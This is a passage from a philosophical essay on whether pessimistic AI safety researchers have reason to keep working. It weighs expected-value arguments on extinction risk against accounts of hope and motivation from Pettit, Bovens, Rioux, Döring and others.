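Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk was 20 per cent or 2 per cent. But a cut of a fixed size is worth less on a pessimist's higher estimate of the risk. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth half a year if the risk is 20 per cent, and half a century if it is 0.2 per cent.

Thorstad tries assumptions more favourable to the pessimist, such as making later centuries worth more than earlier ones or cutting the risk in all future centuries at once, but pessimism still reduces the value of the work. Even cutting the risk in every century by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, adds only five-ninths of the value of one century.

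None of this shows that a pessimistic researcher should quit. If a risk of 97 per cent returned every century, getting through this one would be worth about 1.03 centuries of human life. With 8 billion people alive, that is about 825 billion years of life. If she raises the chance of survival by one in a million, she adds 825,000 expected years of life, which is still a great deal for one career. Thorstad's argument is stronger when the effect is far smaller. Cutting the century's risk by a trillionth of its size is worth less than one year of one person's life, and he points out that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

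His argument also depends on the danger persisting. Many AI pessimists fear one transition, after which they expect either extinction or relative safety. Thorstad calls this view the time of perils hypothesis and illustrates it with two cases. Someone who faces a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but will have a long, happy life if she survives, should spend heavily on surviving. Someone who faces the same daily chance for a year will almost certainly die whatever she does, and should try to enjoy the time she has.

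To model this, he supposes that the risk stays at r for N centuries and then drops to a low level for good. If V_safe is the value of the future once the danger has passed, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N − 1) f V_safe

The second part matters most, and it shrinks quickly as N grows. If the risk falls to 0.1 per cent per century after the dangerous period, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life when that period lasts two centuries, 2.8 when it lasts ten, and 0.1 when it lasts fifty.

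Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so soon. He argues that pessimists fear technology because it has become so destructive, and that future technology will be more powerful still. He thinks appeals to humanity's growing wisdom lack detail. He takes Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which societies spend more on safety as they grow rich, more seriously. But he objects that it treats consumption as the source of the risk, whereas most pessimists worry about inventions. He leaves aside the possibility that matters most to someone working on AI safety, which is that AI itself could end the danger by managing the other risks.

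The pessimist need not be sure that the risk will fall. If she gives a 10 per cent probability to a future where it is 0.1 per cent per century, and 90 per cent to one where it stays at 20 per cent, getting through this century is worth about 104 centuries on average, nearly all of it from the safer future. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's remark that, given the uncertainty, it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humans lasting a billion years. That helps the pessimist, unless her other views require her to treat the safer future as extremely improbable.

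### Work that may do harm

A researcher's work might lower the chance of survival. A technique that makes an AI model easier to control may also make it more useful, and so speed up the development of dangerous models. A campaign to move power from AI companies to governments could help or hurt, depending on how well governments respond to early warnings. In such cases she is unsure whether Δ is positive or negative.

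Suppose a researcher's project will either raise or lower the chance of survival by one in 100,000. If she is 55 per cent confident that it helps, the expected effect is (0.55 − 0.45) × 1/100,000, a gain of one in a million. At 50 per cent confidence the expected effect is zero. At 45 per cent it is a loss of one in a million, and placing a higher value on survival only makes the project worse. Her case for the work therefore depends on a few percentage points of confidence, and she may be unable to judge the project's effect that precisely.

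*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* gives an extreme version of the difficulty. Perhaps the main effect of a person's life will be to delay a stranger on the way home, so that he and his wife conceive a different child, who becomes the wisest person who ever lived. Philosophers call our inability to weigh such possibilities "cluelessness". The researcher can reasonably set this possibility aside because it applies equally to every job she might take, and she has no reason to expect a better child from one delay than from another. Yudkowsky used similar reasoning in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, where he argued that Pascal's original wager fails because its minute probability is matched by equally minute chances of the opposite payoff, not because the payoff is large. If the researcher has a specific reason to think that safety research speeds up AI, that concern does not cancel out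 in the same way.

Choosing carefully can even make the problem worse, an effect called the optimizer's curse. If she estimates the value of ten projects that do no good, and some estimates are too high and others too low, the top project will probably be one she has overestimated, so it will look useful. These errors tend to be larger for more speculative projects. She can correct for this by lowering her most speculative estimates before comparing them with safer options.

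Pessimism also changes the expected value of risky projects. A project might be equally likely to double the odds of survival or to halve them. If survival starts at 50 per cent, the possible gain and loss are equal, so the project is worth nothing in expectation. If it starts at 1 per cent, success raises the chance to 1.98 per cent and failure lowers it only to 0.50 per cent, so the project adds about 0.24 of a percentage point on average. It would then be worth trying even with only a 34 per cent chance of helping. Measured in bits of log-odds, the even gamble would still be worth nothing.

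A pessimist could use this reasoning to justify a reckless scheme on the grounds that humanity has little left to lose. One commenter on "Death With Dignity" argued that people should break moral rules if doing so improved the odds even slightly. Another replied that, on Yudkowsky's view, most people's judgments about such small gains are wrong, often even about whether the odds would rise or fall. If so, someone who thinks her scheme has a 34 per cent chance of helping should suspect that the real figure is lower. A failed scheme can also undo other people's work.

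### Values that do not add up

The calculation so far has counted 8,000 lives as 8,000 times as valuable as one. Many people don't value things this way. Another commenter on "Death With Dignity" wrote that utilitarianism, which in its standard form adds up everybody's wellbeing, is "in different galaxies" from actual human values. This commenter would not accept a year of torture to raise the probability of a good future by an astronomically small amount. They might also have given up alignment research altogether if the odds were as bad as Yudkowsky seemed to believe, but they thought the odds were better.

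A second person answered that they would accept a year of torture to produce ten planets of thriving civilisations. They were less tempted by a tiny chance of a whole universe of such civilisations, and attributed this to difficulty imagining large quantities and to an attachment to certainty that they did not endorse. The first commenter was not persuaded and said they would choose their own child over an intergalactic network of civilisations that they would never hear from. A third would suffer to save ten existing planets but not to create ten new ones because, in their view, preventing people from being born harms nobody.

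More arithmetic will not settle these disagreements about V, but it can show how much they matter. Suppose that a researcher who turns down the pleasanter job gives up something she values at one unit, and that nothing, not even the survival of humanity, is worth more than a million units to her. She should do the work only if her marginal effect is greater than one in a million. If her ceiling is 1,000 units, her effect must be greater than one in 1,000, which very few people could claim. Wilkinson would object that a ceiling like this leads to the problem about ancient Egypt, but she may find that easier to accept than giving up her career for a minute chance.

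She could also reject the calculation without assuming a ceiling. Some decision theories, such as Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, let a person weight an improbable benefit by less than its probability.

Still, AI safety work is often interesting and well paid, and rarely anything like a year of torture. If a researcher would enjoy it nearly as much as her alternative, c is close to zero, and she can do the work for a very small chance of success without holding extreme views about value.

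### Improving the futures in which people survive

Some people think a pessimist should stop trying to raise the chance of survival and instead try to improve the future people would have if they survived. The argument draws on *Better Futures*, an essay series by the philosopher William MacAskill. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, which announced the series, MacAskill wrote that if people survive, they will probably get a future only a small fraction as good as it could have been.

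Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) sets out the model behind the series, in which the value of the future is roughly S × F. Surviving, S, is the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing, F, is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss, on a scale where the best feasible future scores 100 per cent. If S is 80 per cent and F is 10 per cent, adding a percentage point to F does eight times as much good as adding one to S.

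MacAskill's estimate of survival is high, and with a pessimist's figures the comparison between survival and flourishing reverses. A point of flourishing (F) is worth S/F points of survival (S), so if S is 3 per cent and F is 10 per cent, a point of survival is worth more than three points of flourishing. Under the log-odds assumption, one bit of survival work, which doubles the odds of survival, raises the value of the future by 11 per cent when S is 80 per cent and by 94 per cent when S is 3 per cent.

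The argument works better for someone who thinks that enormous improvements in flourishing are possible. If S is 1 per cent, guaranteeing survival would multiply the value of the future by only 100, so a project that made the surviving futures 200 times better would do more. Forethought considers values of F as low as 1 per cent, which allows at most a hundredfold improvement. This reasoning therefore requires an even lower estimate of how good the surviving futures would be without the project.

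Such a project would also be hard to design. A post on LessWrong points out that if survival is unlikely, the worlds in which people survive must differ from what anyone expects. Perhaps attacks on data centres halted AI development, a small group seized power with AI's help, or civilisation collapsed and lost most of its knowledge. A policy that would improve one of these worlds might damage another, and the upheaval that saved humanity might also undo the policy. The post concludes that people should not focus on flourishing when survival is unlikely, even if the best futures are hundreds of times better than the middling ones.

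Forethought gives pessimists one reason to value survival work less. If the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk, then F averages 10 per cent. But if someone's work prevented a catastrophe, the world is almost certainly the badly run one, and the expected value of F falls to 1.9 per cent. Preventing the catastrophe is therefore worth about a fifth as much as it seemed. By the same reasoning, a researcher who pictures a wonderful future whenever she thinks about success may be using too large a V.

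### When the answer is close

A researcher who puts the chance of survival at 3 per cent may still find that the calculation clearly favours her work. Suppose that her career adds one in five million to that chance, that she is confident her project helps, and that she would give up her easier job to save a few dozen strangers. With eight billion people alive, her work saves 1,600 lives in expectation. She could be overestimating that figure by a factor of ten and still have good reason to do the work, without needing hope to justify it.

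Another researcher may accept the same 3 per cent estimate but be only 52 per cent sure that her own project does more good than harm. Each new paper or conversation could reverse her answer, and repeating the calculation with the same guesses will not make it more reliable. She has to decide on other grounds, such as her moral views, the advice of people she trusts, or how much she would enjoy the work.

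If two projects have nearly the same expected value and neither is likely to do harm, a researcher loses little by choosing the one she feels more hopeful about. Hope is a poor guide to whether a project helps or harms, because she could feel just as hopeful about a harmful one. When she is unsure which it would do, she would do better to look for more evidence or pick a project with less power to make things worse.

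## Why people with limited willpower may need hope

A researcher can agree that an expected-value calculation favours AI safety work and still spend the afternoon looking for another job. She has to keep at the work for years, including when she is tired and the news is bad. Like everyone else, she is a bounded agent, with limited attention, willpower and computing ability. An agent with unlimited willpower could act on a sound argument alone and might not need hope.

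Pettit (2004) makes this argument in detail in *Hope and Its Place in Mind*. He contrasts people with Mr Spock, the unemotional Star Trek character, who takes in bad news and calmly adjusts. People who learn that they are seriously ill feel anxious and helpless, and those feelings affect what they manage to do next.

### Acting as if success had a good chance

Pettit starts from advice for people renovating a house. A homeowner who has agreed a price of $100,000 with a builder should make all her other decisions as if the bill will be about $110,000. She may be fairly sure that the builder will keep to his price and still choose cheaper furniture, because an overrun would hurt her badly. The higher figure is a working assumption that she acts on to protect herself, without believing it.

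She could instead weigh the chance of an overrun against how bad it would be. Pettit thinks the simpler advice is better for two reasons. Few people know their own probabilities and values well enough to do that calculation, but anyone can budget for $110,000. The result would also change with every new piece of evidence. If some material gets cheaper, a homeowner who recalculates may start spending the savings, while one who has settled on $110,000 keeps to that budget.

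On his account, substantial hope works in the same way, except that the person wants the outcome instead of fearing it. Whatever she believes, she acts as if it will happen, or at least has a good chance of happening. Just as precaution protects the homeowner from an unexpected bill, hope can protect a person from losing heart and giving up because success seems so unlikely. It also helps her keep working steadily as the evidence changes. Suppose the researcher's credence in survival rises from 3 per cent to 6 after a promising paper and drops to 2 after a worrying one. If her energy rises and falls with her credence, she will get little done in a bad month. Even somebody fairly optimistic could benefit from acting on a steadier assumption.

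Many people find a 10 per cent chance of success depressing, and if they work less because of it, the chance falls further. Pettit argues that people who take heart can "give success the 10 percent chance it really has", meaning the chance for someone who makes a proper effort. If a demoralised researcher would have only a 4 per cent chance, hope raises it to 10 per cent but no higher. An honest forecast of her success therefore depends partly on whether she will keep her spirits up.

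His examples include prisoners who survived Nazi concentration camps, people living with serious disease, and couples trying to save a relationship. These examples illustrate what he means by hope, but they are weak evidence that hope works, because prisoners who hoped and died left fewer accounts. He admits that the common belief that hope helps people cope with illness is based on anecdotes.

Pettit argues that a hopeful person need not be fooling herself. She can be open about what she is doing, like a man who says his builder is reliable but budgets for an overrun anyway. Because she knows her hope is fragile, she may ask a friend not to go through the grim evidence again, and she can do so without deceiving herself. This is harder for a safety researcher, because reading grim evidence about AI is often part of her job.

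He thinks groups need hope as well. People are more willing to do their share if they expect others to do theirs and expect the joint effort to succeed, but their private evidence for both is often poor. A group can get around this if its members openly act as if everybody will contribute and the effort will work. The group tends to fall apart when members go back to relying on their own pessimistic estimates. The small contributions of AI safety researchers add up to much only if most of them stay.

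### Hoping without pretending

The philosopher Cheshire Calhoun thinks that hope helps people do what they already have most reason to do. This fits a researcher who accepts the expected-value case for her project but reads job adverts anyway. The calculation gives her a reason to continue, and hope helps her act on it. If she learns that her project does more harm than good, she no longer has most reason to continue, and feeling hopeful doesn't change that.

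Luc Bovens's chapter *Hope* (2021) explains how hope could strengthen a person's resolve without any working assumption. Bovens adds to the standard account of hope that a person who hopes for something also spends time imagining what it would be like. Someone who would enjoy a singer's concert but never thinks about it doesn't hope that the singer will come to town. Imagining success strengthens a person's resolve by keeping her focused on the goal, and it often leads her to imagine ways of reaching it.

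Bovens thinks fear can also motivate people, by keeping them aware of the consequences of failure. But too much fear paralyses them, and too much hope can lead them to daydream about success and neglect the obstacles. The right balance of hope and fear varies from person to person.

Bovens also argues that hope helps people accept good gambles. He retells the economist Paul Samuelson's story of offering a colleague a bet on a coin toss, to win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused a single toss but was willing to play a hundred. One toss is worth $50 on average, and over a hundred tosses the chance of losing money overall is below one in 2,000. Bovens thinks that people who turn down the single bet often fixate on the possible loss, and that hope directs their attention to the possible gain.

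The comparison only partly fits AI safety. Somebody who takes a hundred good bets will almost certainly make a profit, but a researcher whose whole career adds one in a million to the chance of survival will almost certainly never see any benefit from it. Hope might still help her accept a gamble she judges to be good, but she can't expect to be rewarded for it.

Catherine Rioux's *A Solution to the Puzzle of Difficult Action* describes Betsy, who has decided to run a marathon despite a poor record with exercise. She rates her chances as low, but believes neither that she will succeed nor that she will fail. Her hope keeps her attention on the possibility of success, so she looks for ways around her weakness. She tries different training plans, finds a running partner and pays for a coach. She doesn't have to act as if she were a promising athlete.

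Rioux chose the marathon because finishing one depends mostly on continued effort. Some other goals, including human survival, depend largely on circumstances. Betsy's example therefore applies best to the parts of their work that researchers control, such as finishing an experiment or learning a difficult technique.

Bovens also distinguishes hoping from being hopeful. Someone at a dying friend's bedside may say that she is still hoping but no longer hopeful. She wants him to recover, thinks it possible and pictures it, but she has stopped assuming that things will turn out well. Pettit's account describes being hopeful, while Betsy merely hopes. A researcher to whom acting as if humanity had good prospects feels false or forced might still be able to hope as Betsy does.

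### A cost today and a benefit later

Economists model one kind of limited willpower as giving extra weight to the present. Suppose a piece of work takes a researcher 8 units of effort and adds one percentage point to the chance of a later result worth 1,000. Its expected value is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so she gains 2 by doing it. But if she multiplies the value of everything later by 0.7, then when it's time to work, the benefit feels like 7 and the effort still feels like 8, so she doesn't do it.

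She would have decided differently the day before. Both the cost and the benefit were in the future, so she would have multiplied both by 0.7 and got 7 − 5.6 = 1.4, a gain. She therefore sincerely plans to do the work the next day, but puts it off when the day comes.

Bénabou and Tirole (2002), in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, built a model of how confidence can help such a person. Write Δ for the amount her work adds to the chance of success, V for the value of success, c for the cost of the work, and β for the factor of 0.7. (Their model also has an ordinary discount for time, which is left out here.) Planning ahead, she wants to do the work if ΔV > c. On the day, she does it only if

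βΔV > c

With these figures, the work is worth doing if it adds more than 0.8 of a percentage point, but she will do it only if she thinks it adds more than 1.14 points. She will therefore abandon a project that adds one point, even though it is worthwhile.

Now suppose that she acts as if the work added a little more than it does.

| Gain she acts on | How large the benefit feels today | What she does |
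|---|---|---|
| 1 point (the true figure) | 7 | Stops, and loses a net gain of 2 |
| 1.2 points | 8.4 | Continues at a cost of 8 |
| 1.43 points | 10 | Accepts exactly the costs worth paying |
| 5 points | 35 | Accepts costs of up to 35 for a benefit worth 10 |

A small exaggeration cancels out her bias towards the present, but a large one does more damage than the bias. If she acts as if the gain were 5 points, she might give up 30 for it and end up 20 worse off, ten times what she would have lost by quitting.

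This is awkward for Pettit, because treating a 10 per cent chance as a good one could mean treating it as 50 or 60 per cent. If the researcher used the inflated figure to decide how much of her life to give to the work, she would give far too much. His assumption is safer if it affects her mood and energy but not how much she is willing to give up.

She also has to be hopeful about her own marginal effect. If she acts as if humanity had a 60 per cent chance of survival but still thinks her work adds only one percentage point, the benefit still feels like 7 and she still stops. Pettit allows for this, since he says people with some influence over an outcome should act as if they had a good chance of bringing it about.

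Hope about the outcome may even make a person with limited willpower work less. Bénabou and Tirole note that when a reward is all or nothing, like passing an exam, a confident person may decide that she can get it with less effort. A student may therefore play down her earlier good marks to make herself revise, a habit that psychologists call defensive pessimism. Humanity's survival is also all or nothing, so somebody who came to feel that it was likely might work less hard on AI safety than somebody who was worried.

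### When it is better not to know

In the model by Bénabou and Tirole, accurate information can leave a person with weak willpower worse off. Suppose the researcher's project is equally likely to add 1 point or 1.6 points to the chance of success, and she doesn't know which. On average it adds 1.3 points, which is worth 13 but feels like 9.1. That is more than the 8 she counts for the effort, so she does the work and gains 5 on average. If she learns the true figure first, she won't do the work at 1 point and will gain nothing, but she will do it at 1.6 points and gain 8, so her average gain falls to 4. Someone with perfect willpower would work in both cases and lose nothing by knowing.

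But suppose that the project adds either 0.2 of a point or 2.4. The average is again 1.3, so without more information she works and gains 5 on average. If she finds out which it is, she can drop the project if it adds 0.2 and gain 16 if it adds 2.4, for an average of 8. She benefits from avoiding discouraging news about a project that is still worth doing, but not from avoiding news that the project is worth almost nothing. She can't tell which kind of news it is until she has heard it.

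Forgetting bad news also has a drawback. A person who always forgets criticism may notice the habit, and then she can't trust the praise she remembers. Bénabou and Tirole compare her to a child whose parents praise everything. They conclude that looking on the bright side can help when tasks are very difficult and willpower is weak, but does harm when tasks are only moderately hard and willpower is fairly good. AI safety is difficult, but a researcher who has worked on it for ten years may not have weak willpower.

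### Confidence that improves performance

Besides affecting whether the researcher does the work, hope might affect how well she does it. *Confidence-Enhanced Performance* (Compte and Postlewaite, 2004) describes a lawyer who argues badly when he is anxious. His chance of winning depends on the case and on his confidence, which depends on the share of wins among the past cases he remembers. He sometimes blames a defeat on unusual circumstances and forgets it. This makes him too optimistic, so he takes on some cases he should refuse, but it also makes him a better advocate.

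To compare the two effects, suppose that a win is worth $10,000 and that the cost of taking a case is equally likely to be anything from zero to $10,000. The lawyer's chance of winning is 40 per cent plus a tenth of the share of past cases he remembers winning, so if he remembers winning half, his chance is 45 per cent. He takes a case whenever his estimated chance of winning times $10,000 is more than the case costs.

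| Defeats he forgets | Chance of winning he believes in | Actual chance | Average profit per case offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | 44.4% | $988 |
| One in five | 50.6% | 45.1% | $1,000 |
| Half | 63.3% | 46.3% | $929 |

Forgetting a fifth of his defeats leaves him slightly better off. He takes some cases that he shouldn't, but most of them come close to breaking even, and his extra confidence helps him in every case. If he forgets half his defeats, he loses more on the bad cases than he gains from the extra confidence. Compte and Postlewaite prove more generally that, whenever confidence improves performance, some small bias is better in the long run than none, though they don't claim that more bias is always better.

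The lawyer is confident about his own ability, which is different from being optimistic about the world. A researcher could think she is very good at her job and still expect humanity to die. The model applies directly to her if she performs badly in front of an audience because she doubts her talent, but if she is unhappy about humanity's prospects, it applies only if that unhappiness also makes her work worse.

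### If hope helps, expected value recommends it

Someone who thinks a calculation is enough can accept all of this, because if hope improves results, then trying to hope is one more act with an expected value. Suppose that each year of the researcher's work adds one in ten million to the chance of survival, and that she would last ten years with hope but only two without it. By this calculation she should try to stay hopeful, since, counting the 8 billion people now alive, ten years of work saves 8,000 lives in expectation and two years saves 1,600.

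This is a good reply, but it gives up part of the original claim. The philosopher Peter Railton distinguished a standard of right action, which determines whether an act is right or wrong, from a method of deciding what to do. A surgeon's work may be judged by whether her patients recover, but she will probably operate better if she thinks about the next stitch than if she keeps estimating their chances. Someone who judges acts by their consequences can therefore advise people not to think about consequences all the time, if thinking about them leads to worse ones.

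If expected value is the standard, hope is redundant as a justification for the work. The 8,000 lives justify it just as well for a researcher who never feels hopeful. But it doesn't follow that she should rely on the calculation for motivation. If she would last only two years that way, then by the same standard she should find another source of it.

Yudkowsky similarly kept expected value as the standard but didn't recommend it to everybody as a method. When the imaginary reader in his 2022 post kept asking for a cold expected-value defence of honesty, Yudkowsky told him to stop calculating and go by his intuitive feelings about right and wrong. He thought that some people notice only the obvious consequences when they calculate, and so can talk themselves into robbing a bank for charity. He also presented dignity as a quick way to reach the answers that a careful calculation would give.

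The reply doesn't show that hope is the only method that works, or the best one. If the researcher would last just as long because she liked her colleagues, whichever of the two was easier for her would have the higher expected value.

### Can people hope on purpose?

Even if the researcher concludes that being hopeful would save thousands of lives in expectation, she may not be able to feel hopeful. Nobody can believe it is raining just because someone offers them $1,000 to, and hope may be equally hard to produce on demand.

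Pettit thinks people can adopt hope deliberately, though he says it takes effort. Much of what he describes is action, and people can usually choose how to act. A researcher can go to the office, start a project that will take three years, and reply to a student who wants to join the field. It is less clear that she will feel better as a result, since a person can act for months as if a marriage had a future and feel worse every week.

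Bovens is more doubtful that people can control what they hope for, and gives an example from his own life. He had applied for a fellowship at a prestigious university, which he thought was clearly the best way to spend his sabbatical. But he kept imagining himself writing beside a stove in a snowed-in cabin in Montana. When the university offered him the fellowship, he was slightly disappointed. He still accepted it the same day, and had a wonderful, productive time.

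So a person can hope for something other than what she has most reason to do, and her hope may then lead her to choose the worse option. Bovens also chose and carried out the better plan while hoping for something else. But accepting a pleasant fellowship takes far less perseverance than years of discouraging research, so his success doesn't show that the researcher could do without hope.

Bovens thinks people can influence their hopes indirectly. Hoping well takes some self-confidence and self-control, which hope can also strengthen. People who lack both may still be able to learn it, since Bovens compares it to meditation, which anxious people can learn in small steps. A researcher might begin by spending ten minutes imagining a result she could get this month.

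In *What May I Hope?*, Döring (2014) thinks there is something wrong with hoping for the sake of the benefits. She compares it to Pascal's wager, in which a person tries to believe in God because believing might be rewarded. The reward is a reason to make oneself believe, but not a reason to think that God exists. Similarly, the usefulness of hope gives a person a reason to make herself hope, but a reason to hope has to come from the value of what she hopes for. A bridegroom who hoped that his marriage would succeed only because hoping served his own interests would strike most people as very odd.

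The researcher can largely avoid this problem because she already thinks human survival is enormously valuable, which gives her the kind of reason to hope that Döring has in mind. Even if she spends more time thinking about what survival would save because hope is useful, her hope still rests on the value of survival.

### Planning in a world that isn't real

The greatest risk in Pettit's advice is that a person who acts as if success were likely may choose the wrong plan. Yudkowsky's warning to people whose clever schemes assume away one unwelcome fact after another also applies here. He wrote that if there were a sound argument for betting everything on one improbable assumption, a person could use it only once.

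Yudkowsky gave other reasons to avoid desperate schemes. A lucky surprise might save humanity, but it is unlikely to be the one that a particular scheme needs. Plans in an unfamiliar field usually turn out worse than they look. He thought that a scheme that looked certain to work, even to him and not just to its inventor, might have only a 50 per cent chance, and that one that looked 40 per cent likely to work had practically none. Desperate schemes also take money and people that better projects need, and many do harm.

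Suppose the researcher can join either a project that will add 1 percentage point to the chance of survival whether or not the leading AI companies cooperate, or a scheme that will add 5 points if they all cooperate and nothing if they don't. She thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that they will, so the scheme is worth 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points on average, and she should join the project. If she acts as if the companies will cooperate, the scheme seems to be worth 5 points and she mistakenly joins that instead.

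Hope changes her ranking only if she is hopeful about something that one option depends on more than the other, so inflating everything equally would not have misled her. Unfortunately, people are usually hopeful about something particular, such as a brilliant idea or a sympathetic chief executive.

Pettit can answer the charge of self-deception, because his hopeful person knows that her assumption may be false and will admit it if asked. But acting on that assumption can still lead to worse plans. In the example, the researcher can believe all along that the companies have only a 10 per cent chance of cooperating. She still loses half a point, because she doesn't use that belief when she chooses.

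The comparison with the homeowner hides this danger. If the bill comes to $100,000 after all, she has $10,000 left over and slightly cheaper furniture. Her assumption makes her too careful, which does her little harm. A hopeful assumption makes people less careful, and if it is wrong, they may have nothing to fall back on.

Döring makes a related objection. Somebody who is afraid of going into debt over a renovation can also be described as wanting to stay out of debt. If she thinks that debt is likely, Pettit's account of hope seems to imply that she should act as if she will avoid it, which makes debt more likely. Döring prefers the proverb that people should hope for the best and prepare for the worst. She argues that even Pettit's own examples fit the proverb better. A seriously ill patient who accepts a dangerous treatment isn't acting as if he will recover anyway, and prisoners who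 took their survival for granted would have had no reason to struggle for it.

Part of Döring's objection depends on how she reads Pettit. She describes hope in his account as a resolve to believe that the good outcome is certain or very likely. Pettit asks people only to act as if it will happen or has a good chance of happening, and to set their actual beliefs aside while they do so. The weaker version, "a good chance", also fits the patient quite well, because someone who acts as if a treatment has a good chance of working has every reason to take it. Since Pettit recommends hope to people who are in danger of losing heart, he can say that the homeowner needs precaution instead.

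An AI safety researcher may need both hope and caution, because she may be about to give up and her plans may also have to allow for things going badly. But she can't, in the same decision, act as if the AI companies will cooperate and as if they won't, and Pettit gives no rule for choosing between the two assumptions.

### Accurate credences for the plan, hope for the work

As a compromise, the researcher could use her most accurate credences to choose a plan and rely on hope while she carries it out, because Yudkowsky's warning is mainly about the choice and Pettit's advice is most useful during the work.

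The compromise deals well with small changes in the evidence. Suppose the work takes 8 units of effort and adds about one percentage point to the chance of a result worth 1,000, but her estimate of that gain moves between 0.9 and 1.1 points from week to week. The work is worth between 9 and 11, so she should do it every week. But because she discounts the future, the benefit feels like only 6.3 to 7.7, and without help she would stop. If she always acts as if the gain were 1.2 points, she carries on, and she loses nothing by ignoring the changes.

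Now suppose the estimate falls to 0.5 of a point because another team has solved most of the problem. The work is now worth 5 and still costs 8. If she keeps acting as if the gain were 1.2 points, she loses 3 each time she does the work. Her assumption keeps her going through unimportant news, but also through news that should make her stop. She therefore needs to set it aside at times and look at the evidence again, perhaps every few months or after a major development.

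That may be hard to do if her motivation depends on the assumption. Compte and Postlewaite ask whether their lawyer could allow for his selective memory when he chooses cases and still be confident in court. They suspect he could do so only in part, because thinking about why his forecasts are too high may remind him of defeats he had forgotten, and then he will argue less well. They note that a person who could hold two somewhat contradictory beliefs at once, one for deciding and one for performing, would be better off, but they don't claim that people can do this reliably.

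A man who sets his watch ahead so that he won't be late may fool himself once or twice, but he soon learns to subtract the extra minutes. People can stay overconfident more easily when they get little clear feedback, as after a talk that the audience receives in silence, or when they work in a team and can blame each other for failures. AI safety researchers often work in teams and may wait years to learn whether an idea was any good. That could help them stay confident, but it could also leave a bad plan uncorrected.

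The compromise is easier to keep to if hope doesn't depend on an inflated probability. Döring thinks hope is an emotion in which an outcome seems good and possible, and that it resembles perception more than belief. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who has measured them. She isn't irrational to see them that way, so long as she relies on the measurement. Likewise, a person can stay hopeful about something she knows is very unlikely and base her plans on her actual credence.

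Döring thinks hope becomes inappropriate when the probability is at or near zero, depending on how much is at stake. She gives no exact limit, so her account doesn't settle whether a 3 per cent chance of human survival is enough to make hope appropriate. But feeling inappropriate hope isn't irrational. A person would be irrational only if they acted as if success were certain.

Hope of this kind still has risks. Bovens thinks people who spend a lot of time imagining success find it harder to stick to the evidence, much as it is harder to stop eating peanuts when the bowl is within reach. Hope can also make a bad situation bearable enough that nobody changes it. Peasants who hope for a better harvest next year may never revolt, and a researcher who hopes her project will eventually work may never leave it for a better one.

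She can reduce these risks by hoping for things she can check. If she hopes to have a working tool for detecting deceptive AI models by June, she will know in June whether it works and can choose her next project accordingly. She can want the tool to work, and picture the day it does, without pretending that humanity's chances are better than 3 per cent.

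## Whether hope supports commitments that expected value does not

If hope only helps a researcher do what she already has most reason to do, someone who relies on expected value can recommend it to her as they might recommend sleep. Some philosophers think hope can also change what is rational for a person to do, so that she should carry on where somebody without hope should stop.

Rioux (2022), in *Hope as a Source of Grit*, defends the view that hope can support commitments that expected value does not. Grit is the capacity to persevere at long, difficult projects, such as getting a PhD. Psychologists have found that it is closely associated with self-control. The philosophers Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul think it also involves demanding unusually strong evidence before concluding that one will fail. Rioux thinks hope is a separate source of grit, one that can keep a person going when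 willpower and confidence have run out.

### Two novelists

Gabriel and Jules have each spent two years writing a first novel and have turned down all other work to do it. The same six publishers have rejected both manuscripts. Jules gives up and looks for a job. Gabriel keeps revising his manuscript and sending it out because he still hopes to become a novelist.

Rioux supposes that Gabriel and Jules want success equally and agree that it is unlikely. She thinks it is nevertheless rational for Gabriel to persevere and for Jules to stop. An account of hope should therefore explain both what keeps Gabriel going and why it is reasonable for him to continue.

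She argues that two existing accounts can't do both. Adrienne Martin, who devised the case of Alan and Bess, thinks hopeful people fantasise about success and so discover new reasons to want it. For example, a young writer trying to get pregnant pictures herself working on her novel while the baby naps, and it occurs to her that motherhood might improve her writing. But if this were the difference between Gabriel and Jules, Gabriel would just want success more. Rioux describes two parents whose son disappeared eight years ago. The father is still searching and the mother has stopped, though both may want him back so much that no fantasy could make them want it more. Fantasies can also put people off a goal, so they don't explain why people with grit usually persevere.

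On Cheshire Calhoun's account, a hopeful person's background sense of the future includes success. Hope of this kind helps someone who has already decided that a project is worth pursuing, so the account can't explain why the same evidence and desires make persevering rational for Gabriel but not for Jules.

Rioux proposes that hope affects how a person balances two aims: choosing a course of action that might go very well, and choosing one that is very likely to go fairly well. Gabriel thinks more about how good success would be than about how unlikely it is, and so gives more weight to the best outcome. Rioux calls this a "risk-inclined attentional pattern". Calhoun had rejected a similar idea because she thought that people who focus on the outcome they hope for would ignore discouraging news. Rioux answers that Gabriel can pay less attention to the odds without ignoring them, though she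 admits that this is hard to keep up.

Gabriel and Jules may still not want success equally, and Rioux herself raised this doubt about Alan and Bess. If Gabriel's attention to success is part of wanting it, he wants it more than Jules does, and ordinary expected value can explain his choice. In the later paper, Rioux answers that hope also draws his attention away from the low odds, which a strong desire alone need not do.

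### Giving an unlikely success more weight

To show that Gabriel's choice can be rational, Rioux uses Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. Utility is a measure of how much a person values an outcome. Suppose that an option has a bad outcome L and a good outcome H, and that the probability of H is p. Its expected utility is

u(L) + p[u(H) − u(L)]

In other words, the person is sure of at least the bad outcome, and has a chance p of the improvement from bad to good. Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, lets her weight that improvement by a function of the probability instead:

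u(L) + r(p)[u(H) − u(L)]

The function r never decreases as probability rises, and it equals 0 for an impossible improvement and 1 for a certain one. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A risk-avoidant person might use r(p) = p², which gives a 50 per cent chance of improvement a weight of 25 per cent. A risk-inclined person gives the improvement more weight than its probability. When there are more than two outcomes, anyone using this method starts with the utility of the worst and adds each improvement in utility, weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well.

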